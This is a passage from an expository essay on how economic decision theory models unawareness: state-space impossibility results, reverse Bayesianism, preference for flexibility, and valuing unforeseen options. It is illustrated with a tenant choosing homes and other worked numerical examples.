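Economists had also tried to represent unawareness by keeping an ordinary set of states and letting the agent reason imperfectly about them. In these models, an event is a set of states, and the agent knows an event has occurred if it includes every state she considers possible. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) showed in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that this approach fails too.

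A variation on a Sherlock Holmes story illustrates the problem. In one house, the dog would bark if a man broke in, and the cat would howl if a dog got in. One night there is silence. Holmes concludes that nobody came, but Watson draws no conclusion and still considers all three states possible (a man broke in, a dog got in, or nobody came). He doesn't know that a man broke in. He also doesn't know that he doesn't know it, because he hasn't ruled out the state in which the dog barks and he does know. He doesn't know that he lacks this second piece of knowledge either, and so on at every level, so he seems to be unaware that a man could break in.

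But the only state in which Watson is unaware of a human intruder is the one in which nobody came. "Watson is unaware of a human intruder" and "nobody came" are therefore true in exactly the same states, which makes them the same event in this model. Watson knows that he doesn't know that nobody came, so he counts as aware of that event, and hence as aware that he is unaware of a human intruder. This makes no sense, because although Watson might suspect that he has overlooked something, he can't know exactly what it is without having thought of it.

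Dekel and colleagues proved that the trouble is general. Suppose the tenant has never considered that the council might condemn the building above the bar. Their proof uses three conditions on unawareness:

- *Plausibility*: if she is unaware of an event, she doesn't know that it is true, and she doesn't know that she doesn't know it.
- *KU introspection*: she never knows that she is unaware of a particular event.
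- *AU introspection*: if she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

They add one standard assumption about knowledge, called *necessitation*, which is that the agent knows anything that is true in every state. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the tenant is unaware that the council might condemn the building. Let N be the event that she is unaware of this.
2. By AU introspection, she is unaware of N.
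3. By plausibility, applied to N, she doesn't know that she doesn't know N.
4. By KU introspection, there is no state in which she knows N. So "she doesn't know N" is true in every state.
5. By necessitation, she must therefore know that she doesn't know N, which contradicts step 3.

So an agent who meets all these conditions can't be unaware of anything. Giving up necessitation doesn't help much. Dekel and colleagues show that even if we assume only that the agent knows whatever follows from what she knows, being unaware of one event means knowing nothing at all, because anything she knew would imply the fact she fails to know in step 3. They also tried a weaker assumption, that someone who is aware of a possibility knows obvious truths about it, such as "either the council will condemn the building or it won't". In that case, an agent unaware of one event is unaware of every event and again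 knows nothing.

These results assume, as standard models do, that every statement is either true or false in every state, and that whether the agent knows a statement (or is aware of it) depends only on the set of states in which it is true. Dekel and colleagues think the underlying difficulty is that the same states serve as both the modeller's and the agent's descriptions of how things might be. If the tenant has never thought of the council condemning the building, her descriptions should leave out that possibility, but the modeller's have to include it.

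Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, objected that the proof applies the three conditions in every state. Some states are in a model only to represent what an agent thinks possible. For instance, a model of rational traders who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which the traders are irrational, even though the modeller doesn't predict that any of them will be. They built a standard model with three states in which, at the state the modeller wants to describe, the conditions hold and the agent is unaware of something.

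However, they also found a simpler argument that needs only one state. It assumes that anyone aware of "not *p*" is aware of *p*, and that anyone aware of "*p* and *q*" is aware of *p* and of *q*. Suppose the tenant is aware that the council may grant the late licence.

1. "The council will grant the licence" is true in the same states as "the council will grant the licence, and T", where T is something true in every state. So she is aware of T.
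2. T is the negation of a contradiction, so she is aware of the contradiction.
3. The contradiction is true in the same states as "the contradiction holds, and the council will condemn the building", namely in none. So she is aware that the council may condemn the building.

In the same way, her awareness would spread from the licence to everything else. Fritz and Lederman avoid this conclusion by questioning the assumption about "and". They distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process it. They think standard models may be inadequate for one of these kinds of awareness but could work for the other two.

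Of the two tenants who missed the houseboat, the one who walks past the boats every morning has the concept but isn't attending to it. The newcomer, who has never seen a houseboat, may lack the concept. In her case the assumption about "and" is hard to reject, because nobody can conceive of "there is a houseboat and it is for rent" without being able to conceive of a houseboat. So a standard model might work for the first tenant, but the newcomer seems to need a different one.

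All these results are about events, so they apply to the houseboat only through statements such as "there is a houseboat she could rent". They also don't deal with how anyone chooses.

### A family of state spaces

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, proposed using many sets of states instead of one. Each set, or *space*, describes the world in a different vocabulary, and the spaces run from poorer vocabularies to richer ones. With two facts about the building, there are four spaces:

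- A space that mentions neither fact has a single state.
- A space that mentions only the licence has two states, in which the council grants it or refuses it.
- A space that mentions only condemnation has two states, in which the council condemns the building or spares it.
- A space that mentions both facts has four states.

Maps called projections connect the spaces by erasing facts. For example, one projection turns the state "the council grants the licence and condemns the building" into "the council grants the licence". The event that the council condemns the building contains every state, in any space, whose description includes that fact. Its negation contains every state whose description includes the council sparing the building. The two states whose descriptions cover only the licence belong to neither event.

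The tenant's beliefs are probabilities over one space. If that space covers only the licence, she may give each decision a probability of one half. She assigns no probability, not even zero, to condemnation or to its absence. The proof by Dekel and colleagues doesn't apply to her because some statements are neither true nor false in the states she considers.

Heifetz and colleagues were modelling knowledge and awareness, and Schipper's paper adds an account of choice. He gives the agent a separate set of preferences for each space *S*. At each level of awareness, these preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility. They also obey an extra condition, that she is indifferent between two acts if they lead to the same results in every state of *S*. It follows that she chooses as if she were maximising

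EU*ₛ*(*a*) = Σ *pₛ*(*s*) *uₛ*(*a*, *s*),

where the sum runs over the states *s* in her own space, and *pₛ* and *uₛ* are her probabilities and utilities at that level of awareness. This is the ordinary formula restricted to the things she has in mind.

Schipper can then describe how unawareness would show up in choices. An event is *null* for an agent if changing what an act yields in that event never affects her preferences. When she gives an event probability zero, the event is null but its negation isn't. She is unaware of an event exactly when both the event and its negation are null, as with the buyer who didn't mind which of the three contracts she signed.

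He lets utilities change along with awareness. In his example, someone may like onions more than any other food, then rank them below another vegetable after learning that an eminent expert suspects they cause a fatal disease. He shows that an additional axiom would keep utilities constant, but doubts the axiom would hold in reality except in special cases.

Schipper also considers whether probability zero could still represent unawareness. A modeller can pool the states from all the spaces and give probability zero to every state outside the agent's own space. The expected-utility formula then reproduces the same choices. But the modeller still needs the family of spaces to tell which combination of zeros means unawareness. The agent also couldn't use these probabilities in her reasoning, because she can't think "I give this probability zero because I am unaware of it" without thinking of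 it. The pooled version is another as-if representation, but it has more content than the wrapper because it excludes choices that violate the axioms.

The theory is hard to test. Showing someone an option may make her aware of something new, as when reading the fine print of an insurance policy makes her think about floods. She might prefer *f* to *g* and *g* to *h*, and then prefer *h* to *f* because *h* made her think of something. Schipper notes that she would complete such a cycle only once, because she would rank *f* and *g* differently the next time. An experimenter could mention new events one by one and watch her preferences change, but he would have no reliable way to make her forget an event, so he couldn't test her preferences in every space.

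Schipper's theory covers unknown events but not unknown options. His acts are labels, such as "buy the firm", whose meaning to the agent depends on what she is aware of. This suits a buyer who knows that she can buy the firm but hasn't noticed everything in the contract. But the agent ranks the same full set of acts at every level of awareness, so a tenant who had never heard of houseboats would still have to compare renting one with renting her flat.

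### What happens when the houseboat joins the list?

To represent an option that is new to the agent, a model has to let the list of acts grow. Karni and Vierø built such a model in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2013) by reversing Savage's definition of an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. They start with the acts and consequences that the agent knows, and define a state as a rule that assigns a consequence to each act. A state therefore settles what would happen whichever act she chose.

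Suppose the tenant is considering a garden flat and an attic flat, each of which could turn out good or bad. Two flats with two possible results make 2 × 2 = 4 states. She gives them these probabilities:

| Garden flat | Attic flat | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| good | good | 0.4 |
| good | bad | 0.3 |
| bad | good | 0.2 |
| bad | bad | 0.1 |

The garden flat has a 0.7 chance of being good, and the attic flat has a 0.6 chance. If a good home is worth 80 to her and a bad one 20, the garden flat has an expected utility of 62 and the attic flat 56, so she prefers the garden flat.

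Then a friend mentions houseboats. With three homes and two results there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states. Each old state has split in two, because it said nothing about how the houseboat would turn out. Karni and Vierø's rule for revising the probabilities is *reverse Bayesianism*, under which becoming aware of something new leaves the relative probabilities of the old states unchanged. If *E*(*s*) is the pair of new states that replaces the old state *s*, the rule for a new act is

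*p*(*s*) / *p*(*t*) = *p*′(*E*(*s*)) / *p*′(*E*(*t*)),

where *t* is any other old state and *p*′ gives the new probabilities. The four pairs must stay in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, and together they cover everything that can happen, so their totals are still 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The garden flat still has a 0.7 chance of being good and the attic flat a 0.6 chance.

But the rule doesn't fix how each total divides between "the houseboat is good" and "the houseboat is bad". Here are two possible splits:

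| Old state (garden, attic) | Total | Split A: boat good / bad | Split B: boat good / bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, good | 0.4 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.36 / 0.04 |
| good, bad | 0.3 | 0.075 / 0.225 | 0.27 / 0.03 |
| bad, good | 0.2 | 0.05 / 0.15 | 0.18 / 0.02 |
| bad, bad | 0.1 | 0.025 / 0.075 | 0.09 / 0.01 |

In split A, the houseboat has a 0.25 chance of being good and an expected utility of 35, so it ranks last. In split B, it has a 0.9 chance of being good and an expected utility of 74, so it ranks first. Both splits obey reverse Bayesianism, so the tenant can follow the rule and still not know whether to rent the houseboat.

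The rule works differently when the agent discovers a new *consequence*. Suppose that, instead of hearing about houseboats, the tenant realises that the council could condemn either building. Each flat now has three possible results, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 states, four old and five new. If she gives the new states a total probability of 0.2, she must divide the remaining 0.8 among the old ones in their old proportions, so their probabilities fall to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. Again, the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get.

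This partly answers Shackle's complaint that anyone who adds an outcome to her list shows that her earlier probabilities were wrong. Under reverse Bayesianism, the earlier probabilities were too large but in the right proportions to one another.

Karni and Vierø apply the same rule to the discovery of new *links*, where the agent knew the act and the consequence but thought the act couldn't lead to the consequence. In their example, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, not realising that mosquitoes carrying yellow fever would breed there. After discovering such a link, the agent assigns positive probability to states that previously had zero probability, which Bayes' rule can't do.

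Reverse Bayesianism gets its name from a comparison with Bayes' rule. When evidence eliminates some states, Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of the others and keeps their proportions. When the agent becomes aware of new states, reverse Bayesianism scales down the probabilities of the old ones, also keeping their proportions. If she later learned that none of the new states was the true one, Bayes' rule would restore her original probabilities.

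Karni and Vierø derive the rule by assuming that the agent maximises expected utility before and after the discovery, and that her ranking of lotteries over the consequences she already knew stays the same. They also need an axiom connecting her old and new preferences. When she discovers a new consequence, the axiom requires that if two acts give the same results in the new states, she ranks them by their results in the old states, just as she did before. When she discovers a new act, it requires that a bet on an old state keeps its place in her ranking when it becomes a bet on the corresponding pair of new states.

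Of the models discussed so far, this comes closest to answering pjeby's complaint. The houseboat isn't on the tenant's list until her friend adds it, and the model then specifies some of her new beliefs in terms of her old ones. Karni and Vierø's own examples of new acts include starting a nuclear chain reaction and recording sound. But the model doesn't explain how anyone comes up with a new act. It also doesn't give the tenant a reason to look for one, because before the discovery she chooses as if her list were complete.

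The rule doesn't determine the new probabilities, but Karni and Vierø deny that this is a serious limitation. They point out that Savage's theory doesn't specify initial probabilities either. It derives them from the agent's preferences, and their theory can derive the new probabilities from her preferences among acts after the discovery. This is a fair defence of a theory for measuring beliefs. The theory is less useful to someone wondering whether to rent a houseboat, because it can measure her opinion only after she has formed one.

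### Filling in the missing probabilities

Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, asked what else the agent would have to know. Suppose the tenant learns, when she discovers houseboats, that they have a 0.25 chance of being good. Suppose too that how a houseboat turns out is statistically independent of how the flats turn out. Then 0.25 of each old state's probability goes to "the houseboat is good" and 0.75 to "the houseboat is bad", which gives split A.

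Independence is a reasonable assumption for some acts but not for others. Chakravarty and colleagues think that whether fracking for gas contaminates the groundwater is probably independent of whether importing liquefied gas causes a fire. But the risks of catching HIV from a shared needle and from unprotected sex both depend on how common the virus is.

When acts are related, the agent must also know how strongly. Let *p* be the probability of an old state, *δ* the chance that the houseboat is good, and *ρ* the correlation between the two. The probability that both occur is

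*δp* + *ρ*√(*δ*(1 − *δ*)*p*(1 − *p*)).

For the state in which both flats are good, *p* is 0.4. If *δ* is 0.25 and *ρ* is 0.5, perhaps because all three homes depend on the neighbourhood staying pleasant, the formula gives about 0.21 instead of 0.1.

This completes the calculation, but the most important number, *δ*, still comes from outside the model. Chakravarty and colleagues assume that the agent learns *δ* when she makes the discovery. That may be realistic when the friend who mentions houseboats has lived on several, but it is much less realistic when the agent has just had the idea herself.

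### Should the old proportions survive?

The part of the rule that does give an answer is also open to doubt. Philosophers including Steele and Stefánsson, Mahtani, and de Canson have discussed whether growing awareness should preserve relative probabilities, and in some cases it seems that it should not.

Suppose the garden flat backs onto the canal. The tenant has seen the boats there and assumed they were holiday boats. When her friend suggests living on one, it occurs to her that people may already live on those boats and run noisy generators at night. She would now be sensible to lower her 0.7 probability that the garden flat is good. But according to reverse Bayesianism, discovering a new act should not change that probability.

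A defender can say that the tenant first adds the houseboat to her list, keeping the old proportions, and then uses Bayes' rule to account for whatever else she learned. This works well if her friend told her that the generators were loud, but less well if he gave her no new facts and she only saw the significance of something she already knew. The defender could insist that she made a separate discovery about noise, but under the rule of keeping old proportions, that discovery should leave them unchanged too. It seems better to treat the rule as a sensible default for discoveries that have no bearing on the agent's earlier beliefs. The axiom to reject in cases like the garden flat is then the one about bets on old states.

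In a later paper, also called *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalised the model so that discovering a new consequence can rule out some states the agent used to think possible. Their generalisation is about new consequences, but the tenant's trouble came from a new act.

Chakravarty and colleagues cite a working paper by Becker and others (2021) that reports experimental evidence consistent with people following the rule. They also cite a criticism by Chambers and Hayashi, who showed that when somebody discovers a new consequence, the model gives no definite prediction about her choices among the acts she can actually perform. In the example of the two flats, once the tenant realises that the council could condemn either building, she may go on preferring the garden flat, or she may switch to the attic flat because she thinks the garden flat is more at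 risk. Both choices are compatible with keeping the probabilities of the old states in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2 : 1, so an experimenter could not test the rule just by watching which flat she rents, and would have to ask about her probabilities or offer her bets on the old states.

### Expecting something new

An agent in the original model never expects to discover anything. Karni and Vierø (2016) later extended the model to agents who expect to discover unknown consequences. People often know from experience that they will come across things they haven't thought of. The question is how they could form a probability for something they can't describe.

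*Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper 2022) represents unknown objects without describing them. Before the agent has seen any of the objects, she can't have beliefs about particular ones, but she can have beliefs about patterns, such as "the second object will be the same as the first" or "the third will be new". Schipper suggests that a funding agency could think about research this way, since it can't list future ideas but can ask how likely the next one is to be new.

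He starts from a symmetry assumption that statisticians and geneticists had used to study the discovery of new species. Under this assumption, called *partition exchangeability*, the probability of a series of draws depends only on how many times each object turns up, not on the order. With three draws, for example, "the second repeats the first and the third is new" is as probable as "the second is new and the third repeats the first". The assumption is reasonable if the agent draws each object in much the same way.

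With some further assumptions, two numbers determine all her predictions. Suppose she has made *T* draws and found *k* different kinds of object, and that kind *j* has come up *nⱼ* times. Then

- the probability that the next object is of a new kind is (*αk* + *θ*)/(*T* + *θ*);
- the probability that it is of kind *j* is (*nⱼ* − *α*)/(*T* + *θ*).

A higher *θ* means she expected more novelty from the start. A higher *α*, which must be less than 1, means past novelty does more to make her expect it again.

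Schipper compares this with an urn. At first the urn contains only a black ball, which has weight *θ* and stands for novelty. If the agent draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. If she draws a black ball, she returns it and adds a black ball of weight *α* and a ball of a new colour with weight 1 − *α*.

Suppose the tenant asks ten people what kind of home they live in. Seven live in flats, two in houses and one in a student hall. Setting *θ* to 1 and *α* to 0 gives a rule that the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838. Under this rule, the chance that the next person lives in a kind of home she hasn't come across is 1/11, or about 9%. If *α* is 0.5 instead, the chance rises to 2.5/11, or about 23%, because each of the three kinds she has already found adds 0.5 to the numerator.

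If the eleventh person lives on a houseboat, De Morgan's rule changes her probability for a flat from 7/11 to 7/12 and her probability for a house from 2/11 to 2/12. The ratio is still 7 : 2, as reverse Bayesianism requires. Schipper shows that this holds for the whole two-number family, though some other beliefs with the same symmetry violate reverse Bayesianism. These models also determine the probability of the new kind instead of leaving it open. Under De Morgan's rule, houseboats now have a probability of 1/12, and the probability of another kind of home she hasn't come across is also 1/12.

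This makes some use of the newcomer's indirect evidence, since a record of past surprises now yields a probability of another one. Schipper also shows how an observer could work out *α* and *θ* from the agent's choices among bets, so they can represent her beliefs and not just an assumption by the modeller.

But the theory is about objects that the agent samples, not about options. The tenant can apply it to houseboats only because asking people where they live happens to bring up kinds of home that she could live in too. Even then, she learns only the probability that the next answer will be new to her. To decide between asking another person and signing a lease, she would also need to know how much a home she can't yet describe might be worth to her.

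## Can an agent put a value on options it cannot describe?

The tenant might account for a home she can't yet describe by adding "something I haven't thought of" to her list. Svetlova and van Elst quote the economist Mark Machina, who made a similar suggestion about states. He thought that an agent who expects the unexpected can do no better than add a final state labelled "none of the above", with "a very ill-defined consequence". The expected-utility formula can handle an extra line like this if the agent supplies a probability and a utility for it, but she has to choose both numbers without knowing what the line stands for.

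Missing an option is different from missing an outcome. If the flat she rents turns out to have a fault that nobody has heard of, she has to live with it. But she can turn down a new kind of home, so hearing of one will rarely leave her worse off, apart from the time she spent. Unknown options are therefore mostly something to hope for, but most of the formal work is about unknown outcomes, which can be something to fear.

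### Keeping the menu open

Economists first approached the problem through people's reluctance to commit to a choice in advance. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied choices between *menus*, sets of options from which the agent will later pick one. If the agent already knows what she will want, a menu is worth exactly as much as its best item, so merging two menus produces one worth only as much as the better of the two. Kreps allowed the merged menu to be strictly better than either. He required that a menu be at least as good as any smaller menu it contains. He also required that if adding certain items to a menu doesn't improve it, adding them after the menu has gained other items doesn't improve it either. An agent who meets these conditions chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes.

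In the form that Sadowski gives, the value of a menu *M* is

V(*M*) = Σ *p*(*s*) max *u*(*b*, *s*),

where each *s* is a taste she may turn out to have, *p*(*s*) is its weight, and the maximum is over the items *b* on the menu. Suppose the tenant has to tell a landlord today which flats to hold for her, and will choose between them in the summer. By then she may want nightlife or she may want quiet, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

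| Flats held | If she wants nightlife | If she wants quiet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central flat only | 80 | 40 | 60 |
| Suburban flat only | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| Both | 80 | 70 | 75 |

Holding both flats is worth 15 more to her than holding the central one alone, although she will live in only one of them.

In 1992 Kreps reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies. The tenant no longer has to be able to say what might make her want quiet. She may only feel that it would be unwise to commit herself, and the economist infers her "tastes" from what she would give up to keep both flats. Under Kreps's conditions, however, many different sets of tastes are compatible with the same choices. In *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001), Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini removed most of this ambiguity by giving the agent a richer set of things to choose between,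 so that her choices determine an essentially unique set of possible future preferences. They also allowed for agents who sometimes want a smaller menu, such as someone who would rather not have cigarettes in the house.

This is a clever way to learn about something the agent can't put into words, but it doesn't help with the houseboat. The tenant has to know what is on a menu before she can rank it, so every option in the model is one she has thought of. She may also want to keep both flats for an ordinary reason, which is that she knows her tastes could change and how. Piermont (2017) proved in *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* that this kind of explanation is always available, because we can model any agent who satisfies Kreps's conditions as aware of everything and merely uncertain.

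We might learn more by comparing the menu an agent chooses with what she later picks from it. Ahn and Sarver point out that if someone keeps salad on the menu and then always orders steak, she may have been wrong to expect a taste for salad. Conversely, if she later shows a taste that she didn't allow for when she chose the menu, she may not have foreseen it. But that would be evidence of an unforeseen taste, not an unknown option, since she had heard of salad all along.

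### A plan that covers everything

Piermont studies an agent who is unaware of some of her options. In his example, Hal will get a new smartphone in six months, when three will be on sale. Hal may be unsure which he will want because he doesn't know their prices or specifications. Or he may never have heard of the third phone, and may or may not suspect that there is something he hasn't heard of. If he doesn't suspect this, his unawareness gives him no reason to put off his choice.

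Uncertainty and awareness of unawareness both give Hal a reason to wait, so waiting alone doesn't show which he has. Piermont separates them by having Hal's mother, Avril, buy the phone on instructions that Hal gives her today. If he is only uncertain, he can write a *contingent plan* that names a phone for every combination of prices and specifications. Avril will then buy what he would have bought himself, so he gains nothing by waiting. If he suspects that a phone he has never heard of might suit him better, no such plan will satisfy him. He can't write "if the third phone is cheap, buy it" without having the third phone in mind. He could write "buy whatever I would like best by then", but that leaves the choice to Avril, who would have to come back and ask him.

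Piermont calls a plan *acceptable* if the agent knows now that, when the time comes, she won't know of anything she prefers to what the plan prescribes. Assuming that there are finitely many states, he proves two results:

- An agent who is aware of every option in every state always has an acceptable plan.
- If an agent finds every possible plan unacceptable, she knows that there may be something she is unaware of.

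The agent's suspicion can be wrong. In one of Piermont's examples, she has already heard of everything that exists but doesn't know it, and she still refuses to commit herself.

The test also avoids the problem that asking about an option makes people aware of it. The experimenter asks Hal for his best plan and the payment he would need to be bound by it, then draws a sum of money at random. If the sum is at least what Hal asked for, he receives the sum drawn and must follow the plan. Otherwise he stays free to choose later. Hal does best by reporting honestly, and if he can write a plan as good as waiting, he will ask for nothing. The experimenter doesn't have to mention any phone that Hal didn't bring up, or even know which phones exist.

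This gives pjeby's complaint an observable consequence, and unlike most of the literature, Piermont's result covers unknown options. An agent who doubts that her list of options is complete might pay to avoid being bound by a perfect plan, which an agent who always has a complete list wouldn't do. The result assumes that writing a plan takes no effort and that everyone will carry it out. Even if Hal knew about all three phones, he might still ask for £20 because he didn't want to write out 500 combinations of prices. Piermont notes that someone who doubts that a court could enforce a plan would behave the same way.

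Even from a reliable payment, we couldn't tell how Hal arrived at it. If he asks for £30, he might think he has a 10% chance of finding a phone worth £300 more to him, or a 60% chance of finding one worth £50 more. Piermont's theory doesn't specify how the agent weighs the possibilities.

### When a discovery makes the agent harder to please

Piermont uses the same idea to explain why people sometimes hide options from each other. In one example, Avril wants to hire Hal to write a program over the summer, but he could develop his own app instead. Hal knows two programming languages, each suited to the job in different circumstances. Avril knows of a third, Haskell, that would be better for both of them in one of those circumstances. But if she mentions it, Hal may realise how little he knows about programming and start to think he could do much better on his own.

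In a numerical version, an employer offers a worker a contract for two equally likely states. The worker knows methods *x* and *y* but not *z*. At first, he accepts any contract that gives him at least 3 in state 1 and 4 in state 2, which is the best he could do alone with the methods he knows. Once he hears of *z*, he demands at least 6 and 5.

| Contract | Employer gets (state 1, state 2) | Employer's average | Worker gets (state 1, state 2) | Does he accept? |
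|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* in state 1, *y* in state 2, plus a payment of 1 in state 2 | 4, 2 | 3 | 3, 4 | yes |
| *x* in state 1, *z* in state 2, no payment | 4, 4 | 4 | 3, 5 | no |
| *x* in state 1, *z* in state 2, plus a payment of 3 in state 1 | 1, 4 | 2.5 | 6, 5 | yes |

Using *z* without a payment would be better for the employer, and at least as good for the worker in both states, than the contract they sign. But the worker would refuse it, so the employer keeps quiet about *z*. She can do better with an incomplete contract that specifies *x* in state 1 and leaves state 2 for later. If state 2 arises, she reveals *z*, which gives the worker the 5 he will then demand. (Piermont admits that a gap in the contract might itself make the worker suspicious, and leaves this for later work.)

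After hearing of *z*, the worker demands 6 in state 1, although none of the three methods he knows would give him more than 3. He has put a value of 6 on an option he can't describe. A fourth method would give him exactly 6, but he doesn't know that. Piermont assumes the figure, which is reasonable in an example meant to show how such a value affects a bargain, but the worker would still need some way to arrive at it.

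### Betting on "none of the above"

In their later model, presented in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø try to measure the value an agent who expects discoveries puts on options she cannot describe, using her choices. They add an abstract consequence, *x*, which means "none of the consequences I know of". It may stand for one thing, many things, or nothing.

In their example, a patient can take an old medicine or a new one. Each may succeed, fail, or have a long-term effect, *x*, that nobody can yet describe. With two medicines and three possible results, there are nine states. Four involve only success and failure, and the other five involve *x*. The patient has a probability for each state and a utility for each result, including *x*, and she maximises expected utility as usual. The utility of *x* represents her attitude to the unknown, so it is low if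 she is fearful and high if she is excited.

Suppose success is worth 100 to her and failure 0. The old medicine has been in use for years, so she is sure it holds no surprises, and she gives it a 0.6 chance of success. She gives the new one a 0.65 chance of success, a 0.2 chance of failure and a 0.15 chance of *x*. The old medicine has an expected utility of 60, and the new one has

65 + 0.15 × *u*(*x*).

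If she is indifferent to the unknown and sets *u*(*x*) at 0, the new medicine has an expected utility of 65 and she takes it. If she sets *u*(*x*) at −100, the new medicine's expected utility is 50 and she takes the old one. Her choice changes when *u*(*x*) is about −33.

An experimenter can measure both the probability and the utility by offering the agent bets. To find the probability, he offers her £100 if something she can't now describe turns up, and looks for an ordinary lottery for £100 that she likes equally well. If that lottery pays out 15% of the time, her probability is 0.15. To find the utility, he offers her a choice, which takes effect only if something new turns up, between the new thing, whatever it is, and a lottery over results she already knows. He can settle this bet because the new thing will be there to deliver. He couldn't deliver it in a state where nothing new appears,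 and Karni and Vierø exclude bets that promise it in such a state.

Because these bets mention the unknown, they might put the idea in her head. Karni and Vierø therefore describe a pattern of choice that would reveal the idea without any hint. The patient would rather bet on the new medicine succeeding than on the old one, but when she has to take one of them, she takes the old one. These choices would contradict each other if success and failure were the only results she had in mind, so she must be considering another. The pattern doesn't show that she is unable to describe this other result, which might be something definite that the experimenter left off his list, such as liver damage.

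After a discovery, the patient's probability for *x* may fall, rise or stay the same. Explorers who mapped an unknown region had less left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody could have asked before. In Karni and Vierø's terms, the sense of ignorance shrinks in the first case and grows in the second. Their theory shows how to detect the change from the agent's bets but doesn't predict its direction.

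Karni and Vierø also apply the model to someone who has merely overlooked a consequence she knows about. She may worry that she has left something out when listing the risks of an operation, and this worry affects her choices in much the same way. The tenant who walks past houseboats every morning is similar, but has overlooked an option rather than a consequence. Karni and Vierø leave the anticipation of new actions for future work. The patient in their example knows from the start that she can take either medicine, but doesn't know everything the medicine may do to her.

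### The chance and worth of a surprise

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) presents a more recent model, in which what the agent does not know affects what she decides to try. She has beliefs about what causes what. Each action changes some part of the world and lets her observe some of the results, which she can use to revise her beliefs.

One example is the story of a British governor in colonial India who offered a bounty for dead cobras. He expected people to hunt cobras, but they began breeding them, and some of the snakes escaped. In the model, he expects a utility of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, so he introduces it and ends up with −5. He then changes his mind about how bounties work. Another example is an imaginary tribe that performs a ritual every morning because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise. The sun rises every day, so the tribe sees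 nothing that conflicts with its belief. It expects a utility of 9 from the ritual and 0 from skipping it, so it never tries skipping the ritual, which is the only experiment that would correct the belief.

An agent of this kind will experiment to find out which of her own theories is right, but she sees no value in finding out that all of them are wrong. This is so even if she has had to abandon her theories many times before. Halpern and colleagues therefore add two quantities. The first, *v*\*, is her guess at the value of learning something unforeseeable. The second, *ξ*(*a*), is her probability that action *a* will lead to such a surprise. For a single period, the value of an action is then

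*ξ*(*a*) × *v*\* + (1 − *ξ*(*a*)) × (the ordinary expected utility of *a*).

In the full model, the ordinary part also includes the discounted value of later choices, and the agent updates her chances of surprise after each observation.

Suppose the tenant is thinking of spending the day wandering round a part of the city she doesn't know. Leaving surprises aside, she values this at 30. She gives it a 0.2 chance of showing her something she could never have foreseen, and she guesses that such a surprise would be worth 100. The value of wandering is

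0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 30 = 20 + 24 = 44.

She should go wandering if her only alternative is to sign for the flat worth 40, with no chance of a surprise, but she should sign if she can have the flat worth 55. Wandering would be better than the 55 flat only if the chance of a surprise were above about 0.36, or if *v*\* were above 155.

The possibility of surprise adds *ξ*(*a*) × (*v*\* − ordinary value) to an action, so it adds most when the ordinary value is low. Halpern and colleagues observe that an action with a poor ordinary payoff and a high chance of novelty will appeal only when the agent has nothing much better to do. This fits pjeby's description of how people start to look for new approaches when none of their current options is acceptable. A maximiser with values for *ξ*(*a*) and *v*\* can therefore hesitate over a list of poor options and look for one that isn't on it.

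However, the set of actions in the model is fixed. The governor knows that he can offer a bounty or not, and is unaware only of a causal link, that a bounty could lead people to breed snakes. The model can include the houseboat only as an unknown result of a known action. The tenant then has "wander round the city" on her list but doesn't know that it leads to a boat for rent. This is like the table of muscle movements, which listed every action but left the boat out of the consequences, except that this model gives a possible discovery a value before it happens. But once she has seen the boat, "rent the houseboat" is a new action, and the model has no step that adds it.

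It also has only one *v*\* for all actions, so the tenant can think that a surprise is more likely by the canal than in a business park, but not that a surprise by the canal would be better.

### What could justify the numbers?

Halpern and colleagues call *v*\* the agent's best guess and place no restrictions on it. We can ask whether one guess is better than another.

A track record is the most obvious basis. If the tenant has gone exploring ten times and found something she could not have foreseen on two of those days, 0.2 is a sensible figure for *ξ*. If those two finds were worth 120 and 80 to her, 100 is a sensible figure for *v*\*. Like Schipper's two-number rule, this assumes that the next discovery will come about in much the same way as the earlier ones. The assumption is less secure for *v*\* than for *ξ*, because two finds are weak evidence about a third that may be nothing like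 them. She may also remember her best finds and forget the dull ones. And as Karni and Vierø point out, a discovery can reduce or increase the number of surprises left.

If she has no record of her own, she can reason by analogy. She may know people who moved into kinds of home they had never considered, and she can ask them how it went. Their answers give her some evidence, but she has to decide which cases are similar to hers. Finding a new kind of home might be like finding a new kind of job or like finding a new restaurant, and the two comparisons would suggest very different values.

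If the tenant has no record or analogy to draw on, she has no basis for choosing a value of *v*\*. Svetlova and van Elst quote John Maynard Keynes, who thought there was no scientific basis for assigning any probability to such matters as the price of copper in 20 years' time. "We simply do not know", he wrote. Without such a basis, the tenant can justify either choice by adjusting *v*\*. At a *v*\* of 150, wandering is worth 54, so she signs the lease worth 55, but at 160 it is worth 56, so she wanders. An expected-utility model that permits either choice on no evidence is as uninformative about her as the wrapper was.

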